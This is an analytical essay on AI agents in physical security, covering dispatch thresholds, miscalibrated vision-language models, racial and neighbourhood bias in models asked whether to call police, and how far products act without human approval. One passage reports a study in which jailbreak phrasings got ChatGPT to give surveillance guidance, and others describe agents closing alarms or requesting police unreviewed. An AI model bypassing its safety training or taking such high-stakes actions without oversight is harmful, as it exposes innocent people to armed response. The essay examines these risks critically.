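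Estimating C_FP and C_FN takes more care than the algebra. C_FN should include only the harm that a response could prevent. If officers usually arrive after the thief has gone, sending them might save 250 rather than 1,000, which raises the threshold for dispatch to 67 percent. A missed theft also harms the dealership, while a wrong dispatch mostly harms the man in the car park. With C_FN at 1,000, a dealership that counted only its own expense for a false call, perhaps 50, would send armed officers when the probability of theft was about 5 percent.

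The rule so far leaves out the option of asking a person. Suppose a review carries a loss of 10, including the delay, and the reviewer is always right. For armed dispatch, review then has a lower expected loss than either acting or holding back whenever p is between 1 and 98 percent. For a spoken warning, review is never worthwhile, because a wrong warning carries a loss of only 1. This is a reasonable argument for the arrangement Hakimo describes, in which software issues warnings and people call the emergency services. Real reviewers make mistakes, though, which makes review less valuable.

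It is less clear that a language model should apply the rule itself. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) sets out the same choice between acting and holding. It reports that models without special training fail at this choice even when they have all the costs, because either the probability they state shifts when they have to decide or they misapply the costs. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), a study of emergency medical triage, is more encouraging. Models adjusted their caution to match the cost ratio in the prompt, and a simple threshold reproduced most of their choices. The model still has to supply p, but one line of ordinary code can compare p with a threshold correctly every time, so there is little reason to leave the comparison to the model. An auditor can also see in the code exactly which costs the site chose.

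### How far to trust the model's probability

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. Of the events it gives a 5 percent chance of being thefts, about 5 percent should be thefts. An overconfident model's probabilities are too close to 0 or 1. In a medical screening example from *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026), the consequences of each kind of error put the threshold for acting at one third, the same as for armed dispatch here. When the true probability is 40 percent, the overconfident model gives 23 percent, so the system doesn't act when it should. The same distortion would reduce the 5 percent chance that the man is a thief to less than 0.02 percent, and the agent wouldn't even speak to him.

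Researchers often use expected calibration error to measure how far a model's stated confidence is from its actual accuracy. They group answers by stated confidence, measure the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Ortiz found a calibration error of only 0.018 on 300 multiple-choice questions about everyday videos, when the model received up to 18 frames from each. Withholding the least confident 36 percent of answers cut the error rate among the rest to 9.4 percent, from 23.6 percent when the program withheld almost none.

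Even that result would be marginal for the loudspeaker, because an average gap of 1.8 percentage points is almost as large as the 2 percent threshold. If the model is also asked how sure it is, a "no threat" answer with 90 percent confidence implies a 10 percent chance of a threat, five times the level at which the rule calls for a warning. The median confidence in Ortiz's test was 90 percent, so an agent whose model reported confidence in the same way would speak to about half or more of the people it had judged harmless.

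Confidence should also fall when the evidence gets worse, but median confidence stayed at 0.9 when Ortiz cut the frames from 18 to 6. To keep the error rate near 9 percent, the program now had to withhold 46 percent of the answers. The probabilities the model assigned to its answer choices were no better a guide than its stated confidence. *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) reports that a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was similarly overconfident on a video task where its accuracy was low. An open model, Qwen2.5-72B, also did badly on the task but was much less confident.

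In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) found the worst failure in dark images. Ferdous degraded 100 photographs of food in several ways and asked two small VLMs to name each dish from four options. One of them, Qwen2-VL-2B, was right 99 percent of the time on the clean pictures but 22 percent of the time on the darkest ones, no better than guessing. Its average stated confidence on the darkest pictures was still 0.87. In most other conditions, the probability the model assigned to its answer separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with an AUC above 0.9, but on the darkest pictures this signal also fell to about chance. These results may not carry over to security footage, and larger models may cope better, but a dealership buys an agent mainly for use at night. Ferdous suggests a simple remedy, measuring the quality of the image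 before the model receives it. Software could then turn on a floodlight or send a dark clip to a person, whatever confidence the model states.

Letting the model decline to answer doesn't remove the need for such checks. In *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?* (2026), researchers asked three open models about the appearance of characters in a television series and included the option "I cannot determine this from the video". One model never chose it. The model that chose it most often did so for 11.6 percent of the questions and got half of the rest wrong.

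*VL-Calibration* (2026) reports that extra training cut the calibration error of Qwen3-VL models from 0.421 to 0.098 across 13 sets of test questions. But *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested that method and found that a better score didn't mean the model's confidence depended more on the steps that led to its answer. Confidence depended least on what the model had seen. A model can learn roughly how often it is right without learning which pictures it has misread, so a good average score is not much help to a site with a single camera at a dark gate.

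Designers can also correct the probabilities by replacing each stated confidence with the share of similar past cases in which the model was right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that, across four language models, calibration error was 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence and 0.03 to 0.11 for externally calibrated confidence. Such corrections may not work when conditions change. One that Ferdous fitted on clear photographs helped in most conditions but raised the error on the darkest pictures from 0.65 to 0.76. A dealership would need to fit its correction on its own night-time events, and it may have very few confirmed thefts to use.

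The choice of model also affects how reliable the stated probabilities are. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.103 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 0.367 for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. The benchmark tested language models on written questions, but a small model chosen because it is cheap enough to run all night may have the same weakness in a security agent.

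### When researchers asked models whether to call the police

The most direct test of this kind of judgement is now more than two years old. *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024) used 928 videos from the Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York areas that owners of Amazon Ring home cameras had posted publicly in 2019. Each was under a minute long and showed one person. Paid annotators recorded what the person did and labelled 39 percent of the videos as showing a theft or an actual or attempted break-in. The researchers gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet up to ten frames from each video, told them that the person was unfamiliar, and asked two separate questions, three times each: "Is there a crime happening?" and "Should the police be called?"

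The models rarely identified a crime. Gemini never did, GPT-4 did in 0.5 percent of its answers, and Claude did in about 12 percent. Yet Gemini and Claude recommended calling the police about 45 percent of the time, and GPT-4 did so in 20 percent of its answers. GPT-4 refused to answer the police question four times out of five, so its percentages are based on 538 answers, compared with 2,784 for each of the others.

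The counts that Jain and colleagues published for each activity give these shares of "yes" answers to the police question:

| What the person did | GPT-4, when it answered | Gemini 1.0 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into a vehicle or tried to | 56% | 82% | 42% |
| Broke into the home or tried to | 78% | 57% | 59% |
| Stole a package or something else | 28% | 52% | 44% |
| Came to the entrance and waited | 9% | 27% | 46% |
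| Came to the entrance and left at once | 18% | 65% | 35% |
| Talked to the resident | 12% | 23% | 47% |

The vehicle row includes people trying car doors, like the man at the dealership. Gemini would usually have called the police on him. Claude was slightly less likely to recommend calling the police for a vehicle break-in than for someone waiting at a front door. GPT-4's 56 percent comes from only 25 answers. Overall, when no crime had taken place, GPT-4 recommended calling the police in 12 percent of its answers, Gemini in 39 percent and Claude in 43 percent.

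Repeating the question changed each model's type of answer for fewer than 10 percent of videos. But GPT-4 and Gemini disagreed on 30 percent of videos, Gemini and Claude on 65 percent, and GPT-4 and Claude on 77 percent. Part of this disagreement arises because Jain and colleagues counted "it depends" as a separate type of answer, which Claude gave often. The remaining disagreement means that a seller who replaces one model with another may change whom the police visit, even if the response protocol stays the same.

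The models gave different reasons depending on the question. In one video, a person waited at a front door. When asked about a crime, GPT-4 answered no and described someone checking or reading papers. When asked about the police, it answered yes and suggested that the person might be looking through someone else's mail. A reviewer who saw only the second reason might well find it convincing.

Jain and colleagues also compared the answers with census data on each camera's neighbourhood, which the models did not receive. After adjusting for the activity, the time of day, the person's apparent gender and skin tone, and other features of the neighbourhood, they found that GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend calling the police where more residents were white. The estimated gap between an area with no white residents and an all-white one was 31 percentage points for GPT-4 and 16 for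 Gemini. Claude's gap was smaller and could be due to chance. Without these adjustments, however, Gemini recommended calling the police for crimes more often in majority-white areas (65 percent of the time) than elsewhere (52 percent). Claude recommended it somewhat more often for crimes than for harmless visits in majority-white areas, but at nearly the same rate for both elsewhere, so its advice there gave almost no indication of whether a crime had occurred.

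The person's skin tone did not make any of the models more likely to recommend the police. The pictures may have given clues to the kind of neighbourhood, or the videos may have differed in ways the annotators didn't record, such as clothing or objects. The statistical model explained only 10 to 37 percent of the variation in the answers. Night raised the chance of a "yes" by 33 to 48 percentage points in all three models. Some increase makes sense, but if an agent using one of these models worked mainly after closing time, this effect would push it toward recommending the police nearly all the time.

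These findings come from models that their makers replaced long ago, and no published study appears to have repeated the experiment on video with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest later test uses written emergency calls. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to give each call one of five priority levels. They wrote each of 15 calls in two versions that differed only in a detail about a person's religious appearance, race or gender, and ran every version 30 times in English and in Mandarin.

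The detail shifted the priority of calls about violence in progress by an average of only 0.015 of a level. For ambiguous calls, such as those about loitering or an abandoned bag, the average shift was 0.207, and every shift of half a level or more came from this group. Signs that a man was Muslim raised the priority of a call about a bag he had left in a subway station by 0.39 of a level in English. The same kind of detail lowered the priority of a call about a man loitering near a monument, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the drop was 1.7 levels. When a caller who had been followed home at night described the follower as a Black man, seven of the 11 models gave the English call a lower priority than when the caller left out his race.

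Guey and colleagues suggest that safety training may have dampened the models' response to explicit mentions of race more than to religious dress. If so, the training has replaced one error with another in some cases, because a person who was followed home needs help regardless of who followed them. The average shift was eight times as large for DeepSeek V3.2 as for Llama 4 Maverick. Irrelevant details have the most influence in ambiguous calls, and a man trying car doors is closer to those than to a stabbing. A designer could keep race and religious dress out of the text sent to the deciding model. That should help with details someone has thought to remove, but the neighbourhood effect in the Ring videos arose even though nobody had told the models where the cameras were.

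### Rules that customers write

The customer can introduce bias more directly, by writing it into the instructions. An agent that accepts any threat a customer can describe will accept "tell me when someone who doesn't look like a customer walks onto the lot" or "warn off anyone in a hood". Under such a rule, p becomes the probability that a person fits the description. The model may be 99 percent sure, correctly, that a man is wearing a hood, while the chance that he is a thief may still be 1 percent. If the software compares the 99 percent with its threshold, it treats every match as a threat, and the customer has in effect judged everyone in a hood guilty in advance.

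No one seems to have published a measurement of how often security agents obey rules like these, but a related study tested a chatbot. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain and Vincent (2026) put 110 written requests for help with surveillance and related tasks to the public version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026. Half were in plain language, and half used jailbreaks, phrasings meant to get around a model's safety training. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance for 33 of the 55 plain requests (60.0 percent) and 40 of the 55 jailbreaks (72.7 percent), or 73 of the 110 overall (66.4 percent). The researchers then retried the 22 failed plain requests with a jailbreak phrase in front, and eight of these succeeded.

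The percentages are shares of a list of requests that the researchers put together to cover many kinds of surveillance, including some that could be legitimate. They don't measure how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance requests in general, or show what a camera agent would do with a discriminatory rule. A single annotator scored one answer to each request and decided whether it was substantive, although two other AI models mostly agreed with those decisions. OpenAI doesn't disclose which version of the model the public site was running.

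Many of the requests read like ordinary technical work, and ChatGPT treated them that way, as a security agent probably would too. ChatGPT helped with 12 of the 15 requests about planning surveillance infrastructure, such as camera networks, and with 11 of the 12 that combined several kinds of surveillance. An instruction to a security agent like "Warn off anyone in a hood" also reads like ordinary work and names no race or religion. A filter that looks for such words would let it through, even if the customer has a particular group of local teenagers in mind.

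Sellers could reduce the risk by asking customers to describe conduct instead of appearance. "Anyone touching a vehicle after closing" applies regardless of how a person is dressed, and it better describes what the dealership wants to prevent. Conduct rules can still target a group without naming it. For example, "anyone sitting by the bus stop for more than ten minutes" may mainly catch homeless people. A seller could test each new rule on a week of recorded video before it goes live and have a person check whom it selects. The seller could also keep every version of the rule with the alerts it produced. If one group keeps getting loudspeaker warnings, someone could then find out whether the cause was the customer's rule or the way the model applied it.

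## What the agent can do without asking a person

After the agent has judged the man at the dealership, its software may change one line in an alarm log, switch on a floodlight or get a police car dispatched. These responses differ in how much harm they do when they are wrong and how hard they are to undo. Four products show how far sellers have gone in letting agents act without asking a person: Hakimo's AI Operator, the agents sold by the camera companies LiveView Technologies (LVT) and Verkada, and the Speaking Autonomous Responsive Agent (SARA) from Robotic Assistance Devices (RAD).

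| Response | What a mistake can do | Can someone undo it? | Do the four makers describe it without a person's approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close an alarm | Hide a break-in | Yes, if someone looks in time | Yes |
| Write a report | Put a false detail on record | Yes, while the video exists | Yes |
| Use lights or a spoken warning | Frighten or insult an innocent person | No, but the harm is usually small | Yes |
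| Lock or unlock a door | Trap someone or admit a thief | Only until someone has been hurt or got in | No |
| Send a drone or robot | Cause a collision or film the neighbours | Partly, by recalling it | No |
| Request police | Bring armed officers to an innocent person | Only until they arrive | Some say so, without describing how |
| Use force | Injure or kill | No | No |

The order reflects how much harm a typical mistake does. Closing an alarm comes first because most alarms are harmless and anyone can reopen one, but at worst, closing an alarm by mistake does far more harm than a wrong warning.

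### Closing an alarm

Hakimo advertises that AI Operator resolves false door alarms automatically. For example, when a sensor reports a forced door, the agent checks the video, finds an employee wheeling a trolley through, and marks the alarm as resolved. SARA filters out false alarms before operators see them at OneWatch, a remote security company in Indianapolis, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *RAD's Agentic AI Platform 'SARA' Streamlines GSOC Operations at OneWatch* (2025), which draws on a press release.

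Closing an alarm is an autonomous action, even though it may look like doing nothing, and mistakes go unnoticed at first. A wrong warning angers the customer and a wrong dispatch annoys the officers, but nobody complains that night if the agent closes the alarm on a real break-in.

Closing a real alarm by mistake can even make the product look better. Suppose a site has 1,000 alarms a month, of which five are real, and the agent closes 900, including one break-in. The staff now see 100 alarms, four of them real, so the share of real alarms has risen from 0.5 to 4 percent. Unless someone checks the closed alarms, the break-in counts as one of 900 false alarms that the agent removed.

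Reopening a closed alarm takes a few seconds, but it helps only while the thief is still there. A supervisor who reviews closed alarms each morning is too late to stop the theft, but can correct the record and perhaps the software.

### Writing a report

When an event ends, a language model can turn the stored descriptions, times and actions into an incident report. At OneWatch, SARA's reports include video, transcripts of the spoken warnings, and a time-stamped log of what the software and staff did. Hakimo's *Secure Your Enterprise with Agentic Physical Security* also advertises automatic reports on incidents and building use. Neither company describes a person approving the reports before the software files them.

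A mistake in a report can matter long after the event, because a manager may use the report to ban someone from the site and an insurer may use it to settle a claim. Even the leading system in Mustafa and Husain's test of police video reported some events that the footage didn't support. Hakimo also sells face matching against watchlists, which customers can build from screenshots, and a wrong match could link the wrong person to the incident. Anyone who doubts the report can check it against the video, if the site has kept the footage.

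### Lights and spoken warnings

Spoken warnings are the best documented action that these agents take towards the public. The simplest systems play a recording. Verkada introduced one about three years ago that can tell a detected intruder to leave, according to *Risk vs. Reward*, an article in the trade magazine *Security Management*.

In newer systems, a generative model writes the warning and speech software reads it aloud. Verkada's staff told the magazine that if an intruder ignores a recorded warning, their latest agent can play a message that mentions the intruder's black backpack and spray paint. LVT's marketing gives a similar example. *Deploying Agentic AI in Physical Security* (Wang, 2025) describes a warning that identifies a trespasser by his red cap and his position beside a fence. If he stays, the software can raise the volume, use sterner words and make the lights strobe.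 Wang says the software does all this without human intervention.

The personal detail shows the trespasser that the warning is meant for him. Wang adds that sellers vary the pitch and tone so that the voice sounds less robotic, which may lead some people to think that a guard is watching. A site can play a recorded warning to the wrong person, but a generated warning can also contain a false description. Infrared video has no colour, for example, so a model that uses it to describe a red cap is guessing. If it guesses wrong, the trespasser may conclude that nobody can really see him, or someone else nearby may think the warning is for them.

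Spot AI, another seller, says its agent responds in a fixed order. SecurityInfoWatch's *Remote Security Agent from Spot AI* (2025) reports that the agent first uses lights, then gives spoken warnings, and then asks staff on site to call the police. It gives a gentle reminder during business hours and a firm warning after closing.

Systems like these respond more strongly when a person stays after a warning. A thief might stay because he thinks the warning is a bluff, but a customer looking for his truck also stays, and so may someone who is deaf or doesn't understand English. If the agent's first judgement was wrong, the person's failure to leave can seem to confirm it. Sam Tyner-Monroe of Manatt, a law and consulting firm, told Security Management that agents make one decision after another, so operators need to be able to find the step that failed. Here, a useful safeguard would be to have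 the loudspeaker ask a question, such as "Do you need help finding your car?", before the agent treats a person's silence as a refusal to leave.

### Whether the warnings deter crime

No independent study appears to have tested whether warnings from an autonomous agent reduce crime. The sellers offer customer stories instead. At a construction site that OneWatch monitors, SARA's voice reportedly drove off a thief before he took anything. The taxi company zTrip says in Spot AI's announcement that it has reduced property damage, but it gives no counts. The dealership testimonials for Hakimo don't include counts either.

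These stories may be true, and it is quite plausible that a thief who hears a voice describe his clothes will leave. But we can't tell from them how often that happens, because sellers choose which ones to publish. The timing of a purchase can also make an agent look more effective than it is. If a dealership averages one break-in a month and buys an agent after a month with four, it will probably have about one the next month even if the agent does nothing, and the manager will see a 75 percent fall.

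The share of people who leave after a warning would be misleading too. In the earlier example where 19 of 20 warnings went to innocent people, suppose all 19 left and the thief stayed. By that measure, the agent would have a 95 percent success rate without having deterred the thief.

A fair test of the voice would keep the cameras and lights the same and compare break-ins with the voice on and off, either at similar sites or on randomly chosen nights. It would also need to count thefts at nearby lots, since a thief who leaves one dealership may walk to the next. It would have to run for months, because thieves who return could learn whether anyone comes after the voice speaks.

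Deterrence can also conflict with arrest, because a warning gives the man time to get away before officers arrive. The dealership may be happy with that, but police hoping to catch someone responsible for a series of thefts may not be.

### Doors, drones and robots

The agent would lock or unlock a door by sending a command to the building's access-control system, which operates the electric lock. It might do this when a face matches a watchlist or when a delivery driver the manager expects arrives. Hakimo advertises that its face recognition can "identify and stop unauthorized access", but it describes a workflow that reads badge records and video, spots shared badges and tailgating, and alerts staff. It doesn't mention sending a command to a lock.

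An agent that controls door locks can cause harm by either opening or locking a door. If it opens a door for a thief dressed as a courier, locking it again a minute later leaves him inside. If it locks a corridor to contain an attacker, it may also trap someone in with him. Messaging the security team first gives them a chance to notice either mistake before the lock moves.

A drone or ground robot can also help the agent judge whether to call the police. Some companies sell drones that wait in a weatherproof dock and fly to the place where a sensor has tripped. At the far end of a dealership's lot, where fixed cameras capture little detail, a closer view could show whether someone is holding a key or a crowbar. But either machine could collide with something, and a drone's camera may pass over other people's gardens. A person may also react badly to a machine coming towards them in the dark.

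RAD makes robots as well as SARA. Its parent company, AITX (2026), says that its stationary and mobile machines complement human guards and in many cases replace them. But patrolling a route is a different task from choosing a person to approach. AITX's announcement about SARA describes software that handles alarms in a monitoring centre, and doesn't describe SARA sending a robot to an intruder.

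### Who calls the police

The four products differ most in how they bring in the police, and the word "autonomous" in their advertising doesn't settle the matter.

| Product | What the software does by itself, according to its sellers | How the police hear of an event |
|---|---|---|
| Hakimo AI Operator | Closes nuisance alarms, speaks warnings, escalates | Human operators call, as Hakimo described at launch |
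| LVT | Chooses warnings and lights, and changes them as the person reacts | Software can "dispatch" police if necessary; LVT doesn't describe the steps |
| Verkada | Plays a recording, then chooses a tailored warning or another step | Software could notify police; the company's staff don't mention approval |
| SARA | Reviews and verifies alarms, speaks warnings, writes reports, escalates | Accounts from its sellers differ |

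Hakimo advertises that its agent executes response protocols "just like a human security professional". The last automatic response on Hakimo's list is escalation to security personnel. The company's weapon detector also sends the security team an alert and a picture. Hakimo says the product doesn't replace guards.

LVT and Verkada make broader claims with less detail. Wang says LVT's software can choose to send security staff, police or emergency services. Verkada's staff told Security Management that their agent could notify law enforcement after an intruder ignores its warnings. It is unclear from either account whether the software contacts a police dispatcher directly or alerts a monitoring centre where a person makes the call. A buyer needs to know which, because a person at the monitoring centre could stop a bad request.

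SARA's sellers give conflicting accounts of how much it does without a person. RAD's *Speaking Autonomous Responsive Agent* advertises "autonomous incident processing" with no queue for operators. Isotec, which installs the product, says that it acts without human confirmation and can alert police. In ITWeb's *Rethinking alarm monitoring* (2026), Argustron, a South African supplier, describes faster monitoring that keeps operators in the loop. AITX says in its cautionary notes to investors that SARA supports actions "in accordance with predefined operational objectives and human oversight". All four could be accurate if customers set the product up differently, but then "autonomous" describes an optional setting.

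At OneWatch, operators handle only the events that SARA has verified or flagged. The construction-site theft there is the closest example in these accounts of software calling the police by itself. SARA "triggered alerts to dispatch" both OneWatch's guards and local officers, but that wording doesn't make clear whether a person placed the call.

AITX announced in March 2026 that SARA can work inside Immix, a program that many monitoring centres use to handle alarms. SARA operates the same screens as a human operator, and Immix's technology chief compared installing it to bringing in a new employee. This makes SARA easy to adopt, but a centre would have to check what SARA's account allows it to do. If the account allows police requests, an instruction may be the only thing that stops SARA from making one.

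The industry's account of normal practice is more cautious than some of its advertising. In *AI in Video Monitoring*, Doll (2026) writes that many organizations still require a person to review and authorize contact with police, escalation to dispatch, and any use of force. Doll runs The Monitoring Association, a trade group whose members employ such reviewers, and doesn't say how many organizations do this. Weighing the harm of acting wrongly against the harm of not acting also favours asking a person before sending armed officers.

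### How a police request gets its score

The Monitoring Association also publishes ANSI/TMA-AVS-01, a US standard for telling emergency dispatchers how much a monitoring centre knows about a burglar alarm. The current edition dates from December 2024. The association's *ANSI/TMA-AVS-01 2024 Alarm Validation Scoring Standard* lists nine certified monitoring centres or companies, including ADT and SimpliSafe. A draft from earlier in the revision, *Alarm Validation Scoring (AVS) Standard* (2024), sets out the procedure step by step.

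Every intrusion alarm starts at Level 1. New information can then raise or lower it.

| Level | Meaning | How software can support it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No police request needed | Analysis confirms that there is no threat | The centre closes the event |
| 1 | Alarm with little or no other information | None needed | The centre tries to confirm the alarm with the customer, then requests police if it can't rule it out |
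| 2 | Someone is there, or very probably there, with unknown intent | Video analysis, radar, or a phone's signal | Same as Level 1 |
| 3 | Threat to property | Analysis confirms damage or likely crime | Same, or an immediate request where local rules and the site's instructions allow |
| 4 | Threat to life | Analysis confirms a threat, such as a weapon | Immediate request |

The man walking between the trucks would be at Level 2. Once he starts pulling at door handles, an operator could reasonably call it a likely crime and move him to Level 3. The customer can't raise the level by instruction alone, so a dealership can't have every trespasser reported as a threat to property.

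The draft allows software to do much of this scoring. Level 2 explicitly includes video analysis of footage that no operator has watched. For Levels 3 and 4, the draft accepts "analytical data" as confirmation. It defines this as an automated finding of high probability but gives no threshold for "high". A dispatcher who hears that a threat to life is confirmed may therefore be relying on a model's confidence, which can be unreliable in dark images.

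The procedure also has the fewest checks where a mistake would do the most harm. At Levels 1 and 2, someone tries to call the customer before asking for police, and the call might reveal that the man owns one of the trucks. At Level 4, the centre asks for police without trying to call the customer first. Skipping the call makes sense when a guard has seen a gunman, because delay is dangerous. But if a VLM mistakes a phone in an outstretched hand for a pistol, the same error raises the level and removes the call that could have exposed it.

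The request can be made by telephone or electronically. On the telephone, the operator gives the company's name, the type of premises and the alarm level, then answers the dispatcher's questions about the address, any weapons or tools, and whether someone is on the way. Electronic requests use the Automated Secure Alarm Protocol, which sends alarm details directly between the two centres' computers. Staff at both ends can also exchange written updates, such as when the owner will arrive, without a telephone call, according to a guide from The Monitoring Association (2024). If the monitoring centre later learns that there is no emergency, it must try to cancel the response.

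It is less clear whether software alone may make the request. The draft assumes a monitoring centre that is staffed at all times, and describes a "monitoring center agent" who scores alarms manually or with help from automation. The details sent to a dispatcher include an operator's number. But the procedure neither expressly requires a person to approve each request nor expressly allows software to send one unaided. Sending the request electronically removes most of the technical obstacle, so the answer will probably depend on the centre's rules and on what the local police accept. In Seattle, for instance, a Level 2 alarm based on a phone's signal would still lack the kind of evidence that police require.

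The standard requires centres to keep records for at least 12 months, including the version of any analysis software that affected a decision, though they can keep a written description instead of the video. At least every 90 days, they must review a random sample of alarms from all levels and take corrective action if fewer than 80 percent of the scores were accurate.

That review could catch a badly miscalibrated agent, but probably not a rare wrong closure. The sample is capped at 200 alarms. In a full sample, at least 40 should come from Level 2 or above, if there are that many, which leaves at most 160 from the lower levels. Suppose one in 1,000 of the alarms that the agent closes is a real break-in. Even if the agent had closed all 160, the chance that they included at least one break-in would be about 15 percent.

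In January 2026 the association invited people to help write a standard for monitoring centres that work mainly from video, according to SDM's *TMA Calls for Participation in Development of New ANS* (2026). Security Sales & Integration's *TMA Launches Development of New American National Standard (ANS)* quotes the aim as "repeatable decision-making protocols" for classifying a threat and choosing a response. Such a standard could specify which responses require a person.

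### Using force

None of the four companies describes a product that fires a weapon or restrains someone. Another company, Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons, announced a plan in June 2022 for a drone that could fire a Taser at an attacker in a school. It paused the plan within days as members of its ethics board resigned. Under the plan, a person would have decided when to fire.

The closest thing to a physical response in the four companies' documents is a spotlight. Wang suggests that LVT's system could turn an intense one on intruders "to perhaps disorient" them, and the software is supposed to choose its own lighting. Sites can usually treat a spotlight like a floodlight, but if the beam is strong enough to disorient a thief, they should limit its use as carefully as they would a physical response, because it could also disorient a roofer on a ladder or a driver turning into the lot.

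## False alarms and missed threats

An agent can judge nearly every event at a site correctly and still be wrong almost every time it raises an alert, because real threats are rare. This also makes it hard to measure how often an agent misses threats, since a site may go months without a real one.

### Why most alerts from an accurate system are false

Suppose the dealership's cameras record 10,000 events a day, counting every person, car or cat the software classifies. One event in a million is a real threat, so the dealership faces one about every 100 days. The detector's sensitivity, the share of real threats it reports, is 95 percent. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless events it wrongly flags, is 0.01 percent, or one in 10,000. Those would be very good results, and no model in the VESSI tests came close to achieving both.

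With 10,000 harmless events a day, the detector raises about one false alert a day. Over 100 days, it raises about 100 false alerts and an average of 0.95 true ones, so its precision is 0.95 / 100.95, or about 0.9 percent. About 99 percent of its alerts are false even though it classifies 99.99 percent of events correctly.

For any base rate b, sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, the calculation is

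precision = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

When threats are rare, the odds that an alert is real are about b × (s / f), where b is the base rate of threats, s is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. Here s / f is 9,500, so an alert is strong evidence of a threat. But because the odds start at one in a million, an alert raises them only to about one in 105. For half the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about one in a million.

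A demonstration can hide all this. If a seller ran the same detector on a set of clips in which half showed a theft, precision would be above 99.9 percent, but only because thefts would be 500,000 times as common as at the dealership.

### How much a second check helps

Suppose a VLM checks the detector's alerts, as in NVIDIA's design, and passes 95 percent of the real threats it receives and 5 percent of the false alerts. Over 100 days, five false alerts and 0.9 true ones remain, and precision rises to about 15 percent, which a monitoring centre could manage. But the VLM also discards some real threats, so the share the system misses rises from 5 percent to almost 10 percent.

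The gain depends on how the 5 percent was measured. If the seller measured it on ordinary pictures, using it here assumes that a picture that fooled the detector is no more likely than any other to fool the VLM. That assumption is unlikely to hold when both models work from the same picture. A blurred frame or a dark object held like a pistol can mislead both. If the VLM passes half the false alerts instead of 5 percent, 50 remain after 100 days, and precision is about 1.8 percent.

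A simple example shows how errors become correlated in this way. Suppose that half the detector's false alerts come from shadows and headlights, and half from objects that look like weapons. The VLM passes 2 percent of the first group and 98 percent of the second, or half of all false alerts. Nearly all the false alerts that remain are weapon lookalikes, so a third model with the same weaknesses would pass 96 percent of them. If that model also rejected 5 percent of the real threats, adding it would slightly reduce precision, because it would remove a larger share of real threats than of false alerts.

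The table applies the same error rates to sites with different numbers of threats, each with 10,000 events a day.

| Real threats | Precision, detector alone | With a VLM that passes 5% of false alerts | With a VLM that passes 50% of false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every 100 days | 0.9% | 15% | 1.8% |
| One a month | 3% | 38% | 6% |
| One a week | 12% | 72% | 20% |
| One a day | 49% | 95% | 64% |

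A buyer therefore can't expect the same precision that another customer reports. If a lot with a break-in every week and one with three a year installed identical software, the manager of the first would probably be much happier with it.

Errors in school gun detection can get past more than one check. In October 2025, software from Omnilert, a Virginia company, flagged a student holding a bag of Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. According to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, the state's inspector general for education attributed the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand. Omnilert's reviewers looked at the image and forwarded it to the school district. A company spokesperson said it closely resembled a gun, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. District safety staff cancelled the alert within about two minutes,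 but the principal reported it anyway, and police came and drew their guns.

Another company, ZeroEyes, flagged a middle-school pupil's clarinet, which led to a lockdown, according to Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*. Staff at ZeroEyes's own operations centre validate flagged images, so a reviewer presumably made the same mistake.

A second check is worth more if it uses different evidence from the first. At the dealership, this could be another camera, a few more seconds of video in which the object turns, or the record of who opened the key locker. Neighbouring frames add much less because they share an angle and lighting. Sellers can test for shared errors by running the second check on a collection of the detector's false alerts and counting how many it accepts as real.

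### What Baltimore County's figures mean

Baltimore County's public schools began using Omnilert in 2023 and had it in all 165 schools by spring 2024. The software searches camera footage for objects that look like guns. Omnilert's monitoring staff review what it flags and forward some alerts to the district. Trained district staff then either cancel the alert or validate it and notify the police.

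The inspector general's report, published in November 2025, gives results for two of these steps. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), a Newsweek article produced with the magazine's AI assistant, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 percent of the objects that the software initially flagged. Of the alerts sent to the schools between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 percent required notifying the police. The Banner also gives the second figure and puts the number of alerts in the thousands.

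Some accounts treat this as an error rate. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* states that the inspector general found 99 percent of alerts to be false positives, and the detained students make a similar claim in their lawsuit. But an alert that doesn't need the police isn't necessarily a mistake about the object. Matthews notes that some alerts involved replica weapons or things that deserved a closer look. A replica in a school play, for example, could warrant an alert but not a police visit.

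Even if every one of those alerts had been a plain mistake, 99 percent would be the share of alerts that were wrong, not the share of everything the software examined that it got wrong. The system covers 9,500 cameras, according to the inspector general. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, Lon Engel, a lawyer for the students, claimed that the county has 12 false positives a day. Nobody appears to have verified his number, but it fits with "thousands" of alerts over two years. If it is right, an average camera produces one false alert about every two years. If each camera filmed only 100 people a day, the system would make 950,000 judgements daily, and about 0.001 percent of them would be false alerts. The 99 percent also excludes missed guns, which any full error rate would have to count.

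The share of alerts that involved a real gun may be well below the 1 percent that required police. In November 2025 an Omnilert alert brought police to another county school, where a search found no weapon, according to Hoodline's *False Alarm at Parkville High School Questions AI Security in Baltimore County* (2025), an article written with AI assistance.

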